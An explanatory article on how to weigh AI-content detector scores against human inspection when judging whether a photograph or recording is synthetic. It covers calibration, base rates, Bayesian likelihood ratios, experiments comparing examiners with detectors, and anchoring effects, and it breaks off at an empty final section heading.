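# Reporting whether content is AI-generated when detectors and human inspection disagree

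## What a detector score and a visual inspection can show

AI systems can now produce pictures, video and speech that pass for recordings of real events, and AI editing tools can change a real recording without leaving an obvious trace. Newsrooms, platforms, investigators and courts therefore have to decide whether a file has a synthetic origin, meaning that an AI system generated or materially altered it. They can use a detector, which is software that examines the file and returns a score or a verdict. They can also use inspection, in which a person studies the same content for visual, physical or contextual signs of synthesis, but the person and the detector often disagree.

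In a hypothetical case, a woman sends a newspaper a photograph of a firefighter carrying a child out of a flooded underpass. A detector scores it 97% synthetic. An examiner with ten years' experience checking news pictures studies it for half an hour and concludes that it is real. What the picture editor can honestly write in the caption depends on what each result measures.

### From training images to a verdict

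Most detectors are classifiers. Developers collect a large set of images known to be real or synthetic, then adjust the program's internal parameters until its output separates the two groups as well as possible. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (Yang, Goenawan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual calculation. For each image, the classifier computes a number called a logit, which can take any value and is higher the more the image resembles the synthetic training images. A standard formula, score = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)), converts the logit to a score between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, and a logit of about 3.5 becomes 0.97, which the editor sees as "97%".

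A threshold turns the score into a verdict. Yang and colleagues give 0.5 as the typical setting, and the detector in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of labels in social media feeds, uses it. Hive, a company that sells detection software, recommends 0.9 for AI-generated images in its *Image and Video Detection* documentation and tells customers to refine the figure for their own use. An image with a score of 0.7 would count as synthetic at a threshold of 0.5 and real at 0.9. For video, Hive recommends 0.9 on any frame, so a long clip has many chances to reach the threshold. In the sample output in Hive's *AI-Generated and Deepfake Content Detection Playground*, the values for "AI-generated" and "not AI-generated" always sum to 1, so even a picture too blurred for anyone to judge gets a score for each.

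### Why 97% need not be a 97% chance

The score means that the photograph has a 97% chance of being synthetic only if the detector is well calibrated. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 97 in 100 of all the images that get 0.97 should turn out to be synthetic. (The word also refers to adjusting scores to achieve this agreement.) Researchers measure calibration by sorting past judgments into bins by confidence, comparing the average confidence in each bin with the share of judgments that were right, and averaging the gaps. An examiner who is "almost certain" can also be badly calibrated, and *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) applies this measure to people judging deepfake videos. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) points out that poor calibration does practical harm because moderation systems use scores to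 decide what to send to reviewers, so reviewers never see the detector's confident mistakes.

A detector's percentage is sometimes not on the scale the reader assumes. In *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) compared three free classifiers and had to convert the output of one to make the scores comparable. DecopyAI and FaceOnLive report an estimated probability of manipulation, but Bitmind reports confidence in its own verdict, so a 97% from Bitmind can accompany the verdict "real". They also found that scores could stay high when the verdict was wrong. Two staff members of the human rights organisation WITNESS wrote in GIJN's *Spotting Deepfakes in an Election Year*, an article based on tests from February 2024, that a result such as "85% human" is hard to interpret without knowing the detector's training data and when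 it was last updated, and that most tools disclose too little about either.

A detector can learn to recognise incidental features of its training data instead of signs of AI generation. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, built a detector for fake photographs in marketplace reviews that scored 0.9999 out of 1 on an accuracy measure. Their real images, however, were WebP files and their synthetic ones were JPEGs. When they re-encoded the synthetic test images as WebP, the score fell to 0.7254, because the detector had mostly learned to recognise a file format. Even after two rounds of repair, 33% of 3,000 test images still crossed the decision threshold under at least one of eight compression histories. The woman's photograph reached the newspaper through a messaging app that compressed it, so some of the 97% score may reflect that compression.

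Detectors can also miss images from unfamiliar generators. Yang and colleagues show that a detector whose synthetic training images all came from one generator tends to give low scores to images from others, including Midjourney, because they lack the traces it learned to detect. Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026), in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, report the same pattern for artwork. Their detectors classified many images from a newer model as human-made but rarely classified human art as AI-generated. A low score is therefore weak evidence that an image is not AI-generated. This weakness does little to explain a high score on a real photograph, where compression is a more likely cause.

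### What the examiner looks for

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, sort the visible signs of generation into five groups: impossible anatomy, a waxy or overly cinematic style, objects that could not work, violations of physics, and scenes that clash with social or cultural norms. The underpass photograph has details to check in each group. The examiner counts the fingers under the child's back, follows the straps on the breathing apparatus to see whether they connect to anything, reads the height-limit sign, and compares the uniform with those of the local fire service.

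Some of these checks are becoming less useful. GIJN's *AI Detection Reporting Guide*, written for the Global Investigative Journalism Network by the verification trainer Henk van Ess, warns that good hands and legible text no longer show that a picture is real, and describes an experienced fact-checker who passed a generated image because its hand had five fingers. Yet in *SalArt-VQA* (2026), a test set of conspicuous defects in generated images, the defects were still most common in hands and limbs. A sixth finger is therefore still strong evidence of generation, even though a normal hand is only weak evidence that a picture is real. In faces, the useful details are often finer. When the investigator in Rettinger and colleagues' test caught fakes that a classifier had missed, the most common clues were in the eyes and mouth, such as mismatched irises or teeth without gaps.

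Examiners can check light and perspective against geometry, but the rules are easy to misapply. Lines that run parallel in a scene, such as the top and bottom edges of the underpass wall, should meet at one vanishing point when extended across the picture. *ControlVP* (2025) documents images from several generators in which they do not. Walls that run in different directions have different vanishing points, however, so a real photograph of a building's corner would fail the test in GIJN's guide, which treats more than one vanishing point in a single building as an AI error. Parallel shadows on the ground also fan out in a wide-angle picture, for the same reason that railway tracks seem to meet. Examiners therefore need to take care with the advice in *The Human Guide to Detecting AI Imagery*, a manual from the European non-profit AI Forensics, that all shadows under one sun must face the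 same way. Kamali and colleagues note that a fish-eye lens can also warp a real scene much as a generator does.

Inspectors can also check video for continuity. The manual recommends going through a clip frame by frame, since many faults last a fraction of a second. In one of its examples, a bracelet turns into a smartwatch and back.

AI Forensics cautions that all such signs "are not definitive proofs". Kamali and colleagues observe that real photographs rarely contain cues as definitive as those that can reveal a generated image. No feature of the underpass photograph could prove it was real, so the examiner's "real" means that they found nothing wrong in half an hour of searching. How strongly this supports the verdict depends on how often the same search would miss a good fake.

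People and software also tend to fail on different material. Thakur and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that people reason better than classifiers about meaning and physics and are harder to fool with tiny pixel changes, but are too quick to suspect unusual styles. Classifiers detect statistical patterns that people can't see, but lose them when the file is altered or comes from a different generator.

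### Evidence from outside the picture

Provenance evidence concerns where a file came from and how people and software handled it. The editor can ask the woman for the original file and the frames she took just before and after, search for other recordings of the rescue, and ring the fire service. AI Forensics treats this as a separate step, running reverse image searches and looking for the first posting. According to *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact did not routinely use detectors in 2025. It relied on analysing the media, searching for images and judging whether the scene was plausible. Some files also carry metadata about their origin. Hive passes this on to its customers with a warning that someone may have stripped or falsified it. A watermark, a hidden signal that a generator places in its output for a matching detector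 to recognise, can also point to a source.

Unlike inspection, provenance evidence can give a positive reason to believe a picture. If two strangers had filmed the same rescue from the far side of the road, their videos would be stronger evidence than the detector's score or the examiner's judgment. Provenance evidence can also expose deceptions that don't involve AI. WITNESS found that, audio aside, most misleading footage was either real material with the wrong date or place or made with older editing software. For example, a real photograph of a flood six years ago would pass inspection and should get a low detector score, but it would be misleading if captioned as a flood today.

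### Error types and base rates

A detector or a human inspector can make two kinds of error. A false positive is real material labeled synthetic, and a false negative is synthetic material that passes as real. Sensitivity is the share of synthetic items labeled synthetic, and specificity is the share of real items labeled real. For a detector, both figures depend on its threshold, and raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. With false positives held to 1% of real items, the system in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) caught 58% of fake images and 24% of fake videos.

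Neither figure answers the editor's question. Sensitivity is about images that are already known fakes; the editor has a verdict and wants to know whether the image is one. Getting from one to the other requires the base rate, which is the share of synthetic items among those of the kind under examination, before anyone considers the evidence about this item. Bayes' rule makes the connection, most simply in terms of odds:

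**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The prior odds come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the item is synthetic than if it is real.

Suppose a detector is right on 90% of synthetic items and 90% of real ones. It wrongly flags the other 10% of real items, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 9 (90% divided by 10%). If 1% of all items are synthetic, the odds that a flagged item is synthetic are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. If half are synthetic, the odds are 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

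| Base rate | Synthetic items flagged | Real items flagged | Chance that a flagged item is synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | about 8% |
| 25% | 2,250 of 2,500 | 750 of 7,500 | 75% |
| 50% | 4,500 of 5,000 | 500 of 5,000 | 90% |

The middle row is based on a published figure. On the web page that launched its manual, *The Human Guide to Detecting AI Imagery* (2025), AI Forensics reported that AI content made up 25% of TikTok posts in its own findings. That figure is a poor guide to the base rate among pictures that named readers send to a newspaper, where it is probably lower, or among pictures that someone has already challenged, where it is probably higher. Choosing the comparison group is a judgment, and changing the group can change the answer more than using a better detector would.

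The 97% score depends partly on the base rate of synthetic images in the detector's training set. Yang and colleagues show that a classifier's logit combines the likelihood ratio with the odds of synthesis in that set. If developers trained the detector on equal numbers of real and synthetic images, those odds are even, and a score of 0.97 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 32. If 1% of the pictures in a stream are generated, that ratio implies about a 25% chance that an AI system generated the underpass photograph. This calculation generously assumes that the detector works as well on the newspaper's pictures as on its training images.

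The examiner's opinion also has a likelihood ratio. If the examiner is right on 90% of generated images and 90% of real ones, the ratio for a verdict of "real" is one ninth. Multiplying it by the detector's ratio gives about 3.6. The photograph then has a 3.5% chance of being generated at a base rate of 1%, and a 78% chance at 50%. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the detector's mistakes are independent of the examiner's, both among real images and among generated ones. Their different methods make this more plausible, but heavy compression could mislead both.

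### Disagreement about the facts and about the question

All of this assumes that the detector's developers and the examiner mean the same thing by "synthetic". Suppose instead that the woman admits she ran her photograph through an AI app that removed noise and brightened the scene. The examiner may see no problem, since the rescue happened as shown, while a colleague may say the detector was right because AI processed the picture. They agree on the facts but disagree about what counts as synthetic.

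Three terms help make reports clear. An image is *generated* if an AI system produced the scene and no camera recorded it. It is *materially altered* if a camera recorded the scene and an AI system then changed something that matters to what the picture is supposed to show. It is *lightly retouched* if an AI system adjusted noise, colour or sharpness without changing that content. "Synthetic origin" covers generation and material alteration but not light retouching, and a careful writer specifies which of the two they mean.

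Detection tools and benchmarks use different definitions of AI-generated content. Hive's main model tests whether an image is "entirely AI-generated", and a separate model checks for swapped faces. The instructions in *MIRAGE* (2025), a detection benchmark, count professionally edited images as real, even with a changed background, but count any sign of AI editing as fake. The same alteration can therefore count as real or fake depending on the software used to make it. Partial edits are also hard to detect. In *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), 20 of 24 detector configurations classified as real a photograph of a Mumbai flyover with an inserted bus. But a small edit can leave traces far from its target. When Kuturin and colleagues examined edits by a GPT image tool, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the region the tool had been asked to change.

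Cameras make the categories even harder to separate. In *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI*, Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues (2026) describe phones whose AI zoom and low-light modes invent detail as the photo is taken. They consider most of it harmless, but in one of their examples the zoom changes the letters R and M on a number plate to A and N. That change would matter if a prosecution depended on the plate, even though the phone's owner edited nothing.

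The choice of definition can have legal consequences, because the EU's AI Act requires clear labels on deepfakes from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The definition also affects the base rate, which would be far higher among phone pictures if AI noise reduction counted as synthesis. If learning the complete history of a file would end a dispute, the parties disagree about the facts, and more evidence can help. Otherwise they disagree about what counts as AI-generated, which no detector can settle.

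### How sure is sure enough

Even when people agree on a probability, the decision also depends on the standard of proof, which is how much support a claim needs before a decision-maker may treat it as established. Three standards are common in law. "More likely than not", the ordinary standard in civil cases, requires a probability above one half. "Clear and convincing evidence", which American courts require for certain civil claims, requires the claim to be highly probable. "Beyond reasonable doubt", the standard for a criminal conviction, requires evidence that leaves no doubt for which a reasonable person could give a reason. Courts generally do not attach percentages to the last two.

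If half of comparable pictures are generated, the 78% for the underpass photograph is enough to call it generated under the civil standard, but probably not under the clear and convincing standard, and it is far from enough under the criminal standard. If only 1% are generated, the claim fails under all three. Failing to prove that a picture is generated does not prove that it is real. At a 25% chance of generation, a picture is more likely real than not, but one in four such pictures would be generated. An editor who wants to print the photograph without a qualification should get the original file from the woman's phone.

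## Experiments that set people against detectors

The calculation for the underpass photograph assumed an examiner who is right on 90% of images. In experiments, people's accuracy has ranged from slightly below 50% to 94%, depending on who they were and what the researchers showed them. Detectors' results have varied just as widely.

### One examiner and six tools

The 94% comes from University College Dublin, where Rettinger and colleagues had two investigators test six free tools on 250 images. Both investigators had professional experience of analysing images and video for law enforcement. Three of the tools were classifiers (DecopyAI, FaceOnLive and Bitmind) and three were forensic platforms (Forensically, FotoForensics and InVID & WeVerify). The platforms process an image in ways that can expose editing, but they give no verdict, so the user has to interpret the result. Error level analysis,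 for example, resaves a JPEG and maps how much each area changes, because a pasted-in area often changes by a different amount from its surroundings.

The investigators used the platforms on 100 images, 63 fake and 37 real, and the classifiers on a separate set of 150, 90 fake and 60 real. "Fake" included generated pictures and AI face swaps and, in the platforms' set, some conventional edits. The classifiers' set contained 110 faces and 40 scenes of criminal activity. Before anyone ran a classifier on these 150 images, one investigator judged them all by eye without knowing which were fake. This examiner had never used the three classifiers and could zoom in but not apply filters. For each image, the examiner recorded a verdict, a rating from 1 to 5 of how likely it was to be fake, and the features behind the decision. The session took an hour and 47 minutes, about 43 seconds an image.

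| | Images | Accuracy | Fakes caught | Real images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner, by eye | 150 | 94% | 94% | 93% |
| FaceOnLive (classifier) | 150 | 79% | 70% | 92% |
| Bitmind (classifier) | 150 | 68% | 52% | 92% |
| DecopyAI (classifier) | 150 | 66% | 48% | 93% |
| Forensically (platform) | 100 | 78% | 83% | 70% |
| FotoForensics (platform) | 100 | 74% | 84% | 57% |
| InVID & WeVerify (platform) | 100 | 69% | 87% | 38% |

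The platforms and the classifiers led to opposite errors. With the platforms, the investigators caught most fakes but suspected many real pictures. With InVID & WeVerify, they suspected 62% of the real ones. Ordinary resaving and resizing leave traces that look like editing in the platforms' maps. In one real photograph, several tests reacted to a strongly coloured object against a contrasting background.

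The classifiers rarely flagged a real picture but missed between 30% and 52% of the fakes. All three missed all ten images from HeyGen, a commercial service that generates talking avatars. DecopyAI's average score for those ten was 0.05%, which a user would take to mean that they were almost certainly real. The examiner disagreed with the classifiers mainly on these images, which means the examiner recognised them as fake.

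Overall, the examiner disagreed with FaceOnLive on 23% of the images, with Bitmind on 34% and with DecopyAI on 36%, and was right in 83% to 89% of those cases. When the examiner and a classifier agreed, they were right 97% of the time. A classifier could therefore add little to the accuracy of an examiner who was already right on 94% of images, but its disagreement helped to show which of the examiner's verdicts were more likely to be wrong.

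These figures are a poor guide to the underpass photograph. In 80% to 89% of the Dublin disagreements, the examiner judged the image fake and the classifier labeled it real. In the newspaper's case, the detector labeled the image synthetic and the examiner judged it real. That combination came up only six or seven times per classifier, too few to show who is usually right. A high detector score would not have settled those cases either. DecopyAI's scores averaged 94% on the roughly four real images it wrongly flagged and 88% on the fakes it correctly flagged.

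### How far the 94% can be trusted

The 94% accuracy came from one person. If the 150 images were a random sample, sampling error alone means that person's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 89% to 97%. Another investigator's accuracy could differ by an unknown amount. The results for individual generators are based on ten or twenty images each, and most of the generators dated from 2023 or earlier.

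The images came from research collections, and the way the researchers assembled them may have made the task easier. Sixty percent of the fakes measured no more than 500 pixels on the longest side, compared with 20% of the real images. A person who called every small image fake and every larger one real would have scored 68%, the same as Bitmind. The examiner caught about 34 of the 36 larger fakes, so must have used much more than size, but size could still have helped. The real crime scenes were frames from surveillance footage, while the fake ones came from image generators such as Midjourney, so the two groups may have looked different for reasons unrelated to AI. The examiner was right in every disagreement about a scene.

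The researchers' claims became more careful over time. In March 2026 they called experienced investigators "the most reliable single resource" for detecting deepfakes and wrote that the examiner had outperformed all six tools. But the examiner never judged the 100 images from the platforms' test, so only the comparison with the classifiers is direct. In a later abstract for DFRWS APAC 2026, a digital forensics conference, Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) compare the examiner only with the classifiers and claim just "a higher accuracy point estimate", meaning a better result on this particular set. They recommend the tools for early triage, say nobody should treat them as standalone evidence, and advise investigators to escalate disagreements.

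### Judges and lawyers do no better than chance

*The Authentication Illusion*, by Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier of Florida State University, reports a very different result. In the study, 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, did slightly but significantly worse than chance when classifying 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. The article's abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026).

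Participants' accuracy was at chance for images and audio and below it for video and text. They too readily accepted synthetic images and audio as genuine and dismissed genuine video and text as synthetic. Legal training gave no advantage. Participants were most confident about the medium they judged worst. Doing the task made them less confident, but the drop had little to do with how well they had performed. The three authors use these findings to argue for changes to the American rules of evidence.

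Someone with no useful information should get about half the answers right. To do worse, people have to misread some cues, for instance by taking an awkward pause in a genuine video as a sign that it is fake. With 1,783 participants, even a small shortfall is statistically significant. But the 28 items covered four media, an average of seven each, so a few odd-looking genuine clips could have pulled the result for video below half. The experiment is strong evidence about how people judge these items, but weaker evidence about how they judge video in general.

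### Why the two results differ

The mix of media explains only part of the gap. On still images alone, the Florida State participants performed at chance level, while the Dublin examiner was right 94% of the time.

Expertise is a better candidate. The Dublin examiner's experience was in analysing images, which may be why it helped when judges' legal experience did not. But related skills do not always carry over. Maiano, Benova and colleagues (2024) describe research in which people with an exceptional memory for faces were no better than others at spotting deepfake videos, and police officers' skill with faces did not predict their success either.

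The evidence on training is mixed. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which three kinds of training each improved people's accuracy on generated faces. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites a large study in which a lesson on visual faults helped very little. A newspaper deciding how much weight to give its examiner would learn more from testing that person on images of known origin than from reading their CV.

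The choice of items can affect results as much as the choice of people. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, showed 136 lay people the kind of images that turn up in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. Each person judged ten real and ten generated images, and overall they were right 64.8% of the time. They caught 93% of the fakes from Qwen-Image-Plus, nearly matching the Dublin examiner, but 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, which is no better than guessing. Both generators had worked from the same written descriptions, so a researcher's choice of generator could have greatly changed how skilled these participants appeared.

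Subject matter also affected people's judgments. Tan and colleagues' participants rejected 51% of real receipts as fake, but only 27.5% of real photographs of defective products. They often cited creases and warping as signs that a receipt was fake, though both are normal in thermal paper.

Other experiments also show that people's accuracy depends on which images are selected. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) deliberately assembled 120 difficult pictures, and 165 users averaged 54% accuracy. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people identified 58% of generated images of everyday life but 40% of those showing special scenes. They correctly judged about 80% of the real images in both groups to be real.

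Pavão's users spent an average of 7.3 seconds on each picture, far less than the Dublin examiner, but taking longer does not guarantee a better answer. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, where participants could not zoom in, the fastest fifth of answers were right 72% of the time. The slowest fifth, which took a median of two minutes, were right 61% of the time. The researchers interpret a long response time as a sign that the person cannot resolve the image. The underpass examiner's half hour may reflect a hard picture as much as a thorough search.

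The experiments also conflict on whether confidence indicates accuracy. Tan and colleagues' participants were right 82% of the time when completely certain and about 30% at the second-lowest of seven confidence levels. Maiano and colleagues tested 120 people on 48 faces. Average accuracy was 71%, and more confident answers were again more often right. Both teams used only still images. Confidence may help rank one person's judgments of photographs but mislead when that person moves to video. That would fit the Florida State result, but none of these experiments tested it.

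Expertise and item selection could each account for most of the difference between the Dublin and Florida State results. Separating their effects would require showing trained image examiners and judges the same items.

### Familiar and unfamiliar material

The results that Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues report in *Is this real?* (2026) are less general than the University of Florida's news release about them, *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans*. According to the release, software is now better than people at detecting deepfakes in still pictures, while people are better at detecting them in video.

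In the first study, 2,203 undergraduates each rated 200 faces, half real and half generated by StyleGAN2. In the second, 1,901 undergraduates watched 70 ten-second clips of people talking, half of them deepfakes. The researchers ran two detectors on each kind of material, and the table shows the better detector's results for each.

| | Fakes caught | Real items accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
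| Faces: detector | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Faces: students | 31% | 67% | 49% |
| Videos: detector | 83% | 14% | 49% |
| Videos: students | 50% | 75% | 63% |

The test with faces favoured the software because the researchers had removed generated faces with visible faults. This took away much of what a person could have noticed but left any statistical traces of generation in the remaining faces. On video, the detector scored 49% because it labelled nearly everything fake, including 86% of the genuine clips. The other video detector scored 39%.

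The university suggests in its news release that people picked up inconsistencies in movement, expression and timing. They may have, but the detectors were also at a disadvantage. The clips came from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public contest, and the researchers deliberately chose detectors that had not been trained on the contest's videos. The contest's winning detector did much better, with 78% accuracy on a different selection of 54 clips from the same collection (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond AI advice*).

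Detectors can lose their advantage over people on still pictures in the same way. Tan and colleagues ran three specialised detectors on their 1,200 generated photographs. One identified none of them, another 9.2%, and the third, CNNDetect, 1.2%. CNNDetect appears to be the same program that scored 97% on the Florida faces. Lay people identified 65% of the photographs that CNNDetect missed.

The pattern is clearest in audio. In *Warning*, a study of synthetic speech, detectors perfectly separated real from fake recordings when these resembled their training data. On unfamiliar recordings, they scored 25% on a measure where guessing gives 50%, while people scored about 74%. Training on similar material is a better guide to a detector's reliability than whether the file is a picture or a video.

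Tan and colleagues also gave their photographs to four general-purpose AI models. None of the models labeled a real photograph as fake, but on average they detected only 44% of the generated ones. The researchers then measured how strongly each pair of judges tended to be right and wrong on the same images, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means complete overlap. Pairs of AI models scored between 0.66 and 0.84, and people paired with a model scored between 0.26 and 0.34. Once one model has judged an image, a person's judgment therefore adds more new information than another model's. On 15% of the images, however, most of the people and most of the models were wrong.

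### What happens when people see the score

An examiner's opinion may no longer be independent once they have seen the detector's score. People's estimates tend to shift towards a number they saw first, which psychologists call anchoring. People also tend to defer to automated systems when they are unsure, which researchers call automation bias.

Matthew Groh and colleagues ran an early experiment with deepfake videos in 2022. Participants watched a clip and used a slider to rate how sure they were that it was fake. They then saw a detector's estimate and could revise their rating. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), which reuses the data, reports that the detector's estimated accuracy on new material was 65%. According to Maiano and colleagues, between 13% and 37% of ordinary participants outperformed the leading detector, and combining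 people's judgments with the detector's improved the group's overall result.

Berger and colleagues reanalysed Groh's data together with nine other datasets, for a total of more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and judging headlines. Their estimates imply that seeing the AI's advice raised people's accuracy by about 5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was wrong. Accuracy rose overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. If a newspaper's detector is unreliable on compressed photographs, its staff could judge those photographs less accurately with the detector than without it.

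These participants did not readily defer to the AI. They switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it correctly contradicted them, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it wrongly contradicted them. In several of the experiments, including Groh's, participants committed to an answer before seeing the AI's advice.

Detector scores can have much larger effects on people who have not yet formed a view. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, gave 214 university teachers the same student essay with an invented detection report that put its AI content at 7% for some teachers and 87% for others. The average mark was 73 out of 100 with the low figure and 61 with the high one. When the report also highlighted four ordinary sentences in red, the averages were 72 and 52.

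Teachers had good reason to suspect AI more after reading "87%", since a detector's result is evidence. But the score also changed how they judged the essay itself. They rated its logical structure 3.5 instead of 4.5, although the structure was identical. The experiment used one text and two extreme scores, and the teachers knew nothing about the student, so the effect on a professional studying a photograph is probably smaller. Even so, an examiner who has read "97% synthetic" may similarly see an ordinary blur on the firefighter's sleeve as a fault.

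Research on images gives some support to this concern. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, researchers showed people real photographs and described some as AI-generated. The paper concludes that a belief about an image's origin can affect perception itself, and at an early stage. However, being told the answer does not seem to make people better at finding the evidence. The experiment in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* found that warning labels did not enable viewers to spot a video's irregularities for themselves. An examiner who confirms a detector's verdict after reading it may therefore add little new information.

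A warning can also have too little effect. In a September 2024 experiment reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, people watched a deepfake that made a woman appear guilty. Of the 56 viewers who got no warning, 87.5% believed she was guilty, as did 56% of the 50 who were specifically warned that the video was fake.

Few of these results concern trained examiners using current detectors. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), a study of repeated exposure to deepfakes, recommends controlled experiments on whether detector scores, displays of uncertainty or explanations improve people's judgments. These experiments would measure accuracy, reliance on the software and performance on new material.

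### Recording the inspection first

Forensic scientists deal with this problem using a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner studies the disputed item and writes down what it shows before seeing anything that might suggest the answer. The Dublin team's examiner likewise judged all 150 images before anyone ran a classifier. If the examiner had seen the classifier's results first, the 97% accuracy on images where the two agreed could partly have reflected the examiner copying the software.

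The order also helps keep the two likelihood ratios independent, as they must be for multiplying them to be valid. If the score has influenced the examiner, multiplying the ratios counts some of the detector's evidence twice.

For the underpass photograph, the picture editor would give the examiner the image without the detector's score. The examiner would also need to know where the woman says she took the picture, in order to check the uniform and the height-limit sign. The editor should withhold a colleague's suspicion that the picture is fake, because it doesn't help with either check. The examiner would then record a verdict, a level of confidence and the specific features behind them, as the Dublin examiner did. Someone else would run the detector only after that, and note its name, the date and the score. The examiner may change their mind after seeing the result, provided the file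 keeps both opinions and the reason for the change.

If the detector and the first examiner disagree, the editor can ask a second examiner who has seen neither result. Berger and colleagues tested this arrangement by recombining judgments from their ten datasets. When a person and the AI independently agreed, the researchers accepted that answer. Otherwise, a second person who had not seen the AI's advice decided. In all ten datasets, this did better than giving people the advice directly, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

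When the AI was correct, the second person agreed with it 71% of the time, while 34% of advised people switched to its answer. But when the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, because cases that are difficult for the AI are often difficult for people too. The method also takes more work, since 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person.

Berger and colleagues give a formula for the expected accuracy if all the errors are independent. With *h* for the accuracy of each person and *a* for that of the AI, it is:

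**accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h**

The three terms cover the ways to reach a right answer: the first person and the detector are both right, only the first person is right and the second agrees, or only the detector is right and the second person agrees with it. If both people match the Dublin examiner's 94% and the detector matches FaceOnLive's 79%, the result is about 97%. That is optimistic, because a second examiner would probably struggle with some of the same images. If both people are at chance, like the Florida State participants on still images, the result is about 65%, well below the detector's 79% alone, so a second opinion is worth having only from someone who can do the task.

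If the newspaper's examiner had already seen the 97% score, anchoring would have pushed them towards "synthetic", so that would be no reason to discount their verdict of "real". A verdict of "synthetic" from them would have been weaker evidence than one from someone who had not seen the score.

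## Turning a detector score into a statement of evidential strength

Suppose the examiner has recorded a verdict on the underpass photograph and a colleague has then run the detector. The picture editor has two results and needs one statement of how strongly they support a claim. Forensic scientists express that strength as a likelihood ratio. The earlier calculation gave a ratio of about 32 for a 97% score, but it assumed the detector was well calibrated. Justifying such a figure requires measuring how often the detector gives similar scores to real and to synthetic material. Work on recorded speech shows how to do this.

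### From a raw score to a likelihood ratio

*Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (Negroni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes five small detectors for synthetic speech. Each targets a single fault: jumps in pitch, over-smoothed sound, damaged phase (the timing of the waves that make up a sound), odd drops in loudness, or narrow ringing tones. The team trained each detector on real recordings with and without its fault artificially added, so that only the fault distinguished the two groups.

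A detector's raw score has no fixed meaning. To interpret it, the team ran each detector on a calibration set of recordings they knew to be real or fake. They estimated how common each score was among the fakes and among the real recordings. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio for a new recording with that score.

The team made these estimates in two ways. One begins with Platt scaling, which uses an S-shaped (logistic) formula, 1 / (1 + e^(as + b)), to convert the raw score *s* to a number between 0 and 1, with *a* and *b* chosen to fit the calibration set. A program then draws a smooth curve over each group's scores. The curves can take any shape, but they can have bumps, so a higher score sometimes produces a lower ratio.

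The other method assumes that each group's scores form a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that both curves are equally wide. The logarithm of the ratio then changes in a straight line with the score:

**log LR = a × s + b, where a = (F − R) / σ² and b = −a × (F + R) / 2**

*F* and *R* are the average scores of the fakes and the real recordings, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures the width of the curves. Suppose *F* is 0.8, *R* is 0.2 and σ is 0.5. Then *a* is 2.4 and *b* is −1.2. A score of 0.5 gives a log ratio of 0, or a likelihood ratio of 1, which favours neither side. A score of 0.97 gives a log ratio of 1.13, or a likelihood ratio of about 3. This is far below the 32 in the earlier calculation because the groups overlap so much that many real recordings also get high scores.

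Log ratios are convenient because adding them is the same as multiplying the ratios. Negroni and colleagues added the log ratios from their five detectors, which is valid only if the detectors' evidence is independent among real recordings and among fakes. Adding worked better than using only the largest log ratio or training a program to weight them.

### Why the court sets the threshold

A likelihood ratio does not say whether to call a recording fake. Decision theory gives a rule for that, which is to call it fake when

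**LR > (cost of a false positive ÷ cost of a false negative) × (prior odds that it is real)**

If half of comparable recordings are fake and both errors are equally bad, any likelihood ratio above 1 in favor of "fake" is enough to justify rejecting a recording. If wrongly rejecting a genuine recording is ten times worse than accepting a fake one, the ratio must exceed 10. If, in addition, only 1% of comparable recordings are fake, it must exceed 990.

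An examiner can't determine the prior odds or the costs from the sound of the recording. Negroni and colleagues therefore have the forensic examiner produce the ratio and leave the prior odds and the costs to the court. The court may know things the examiner doesn't, such as what a witness to the phone call remembers. An examiner who reports that a recording is "probably fake" has already assumed some prior odds, often without stating them.

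### Checking the ratios

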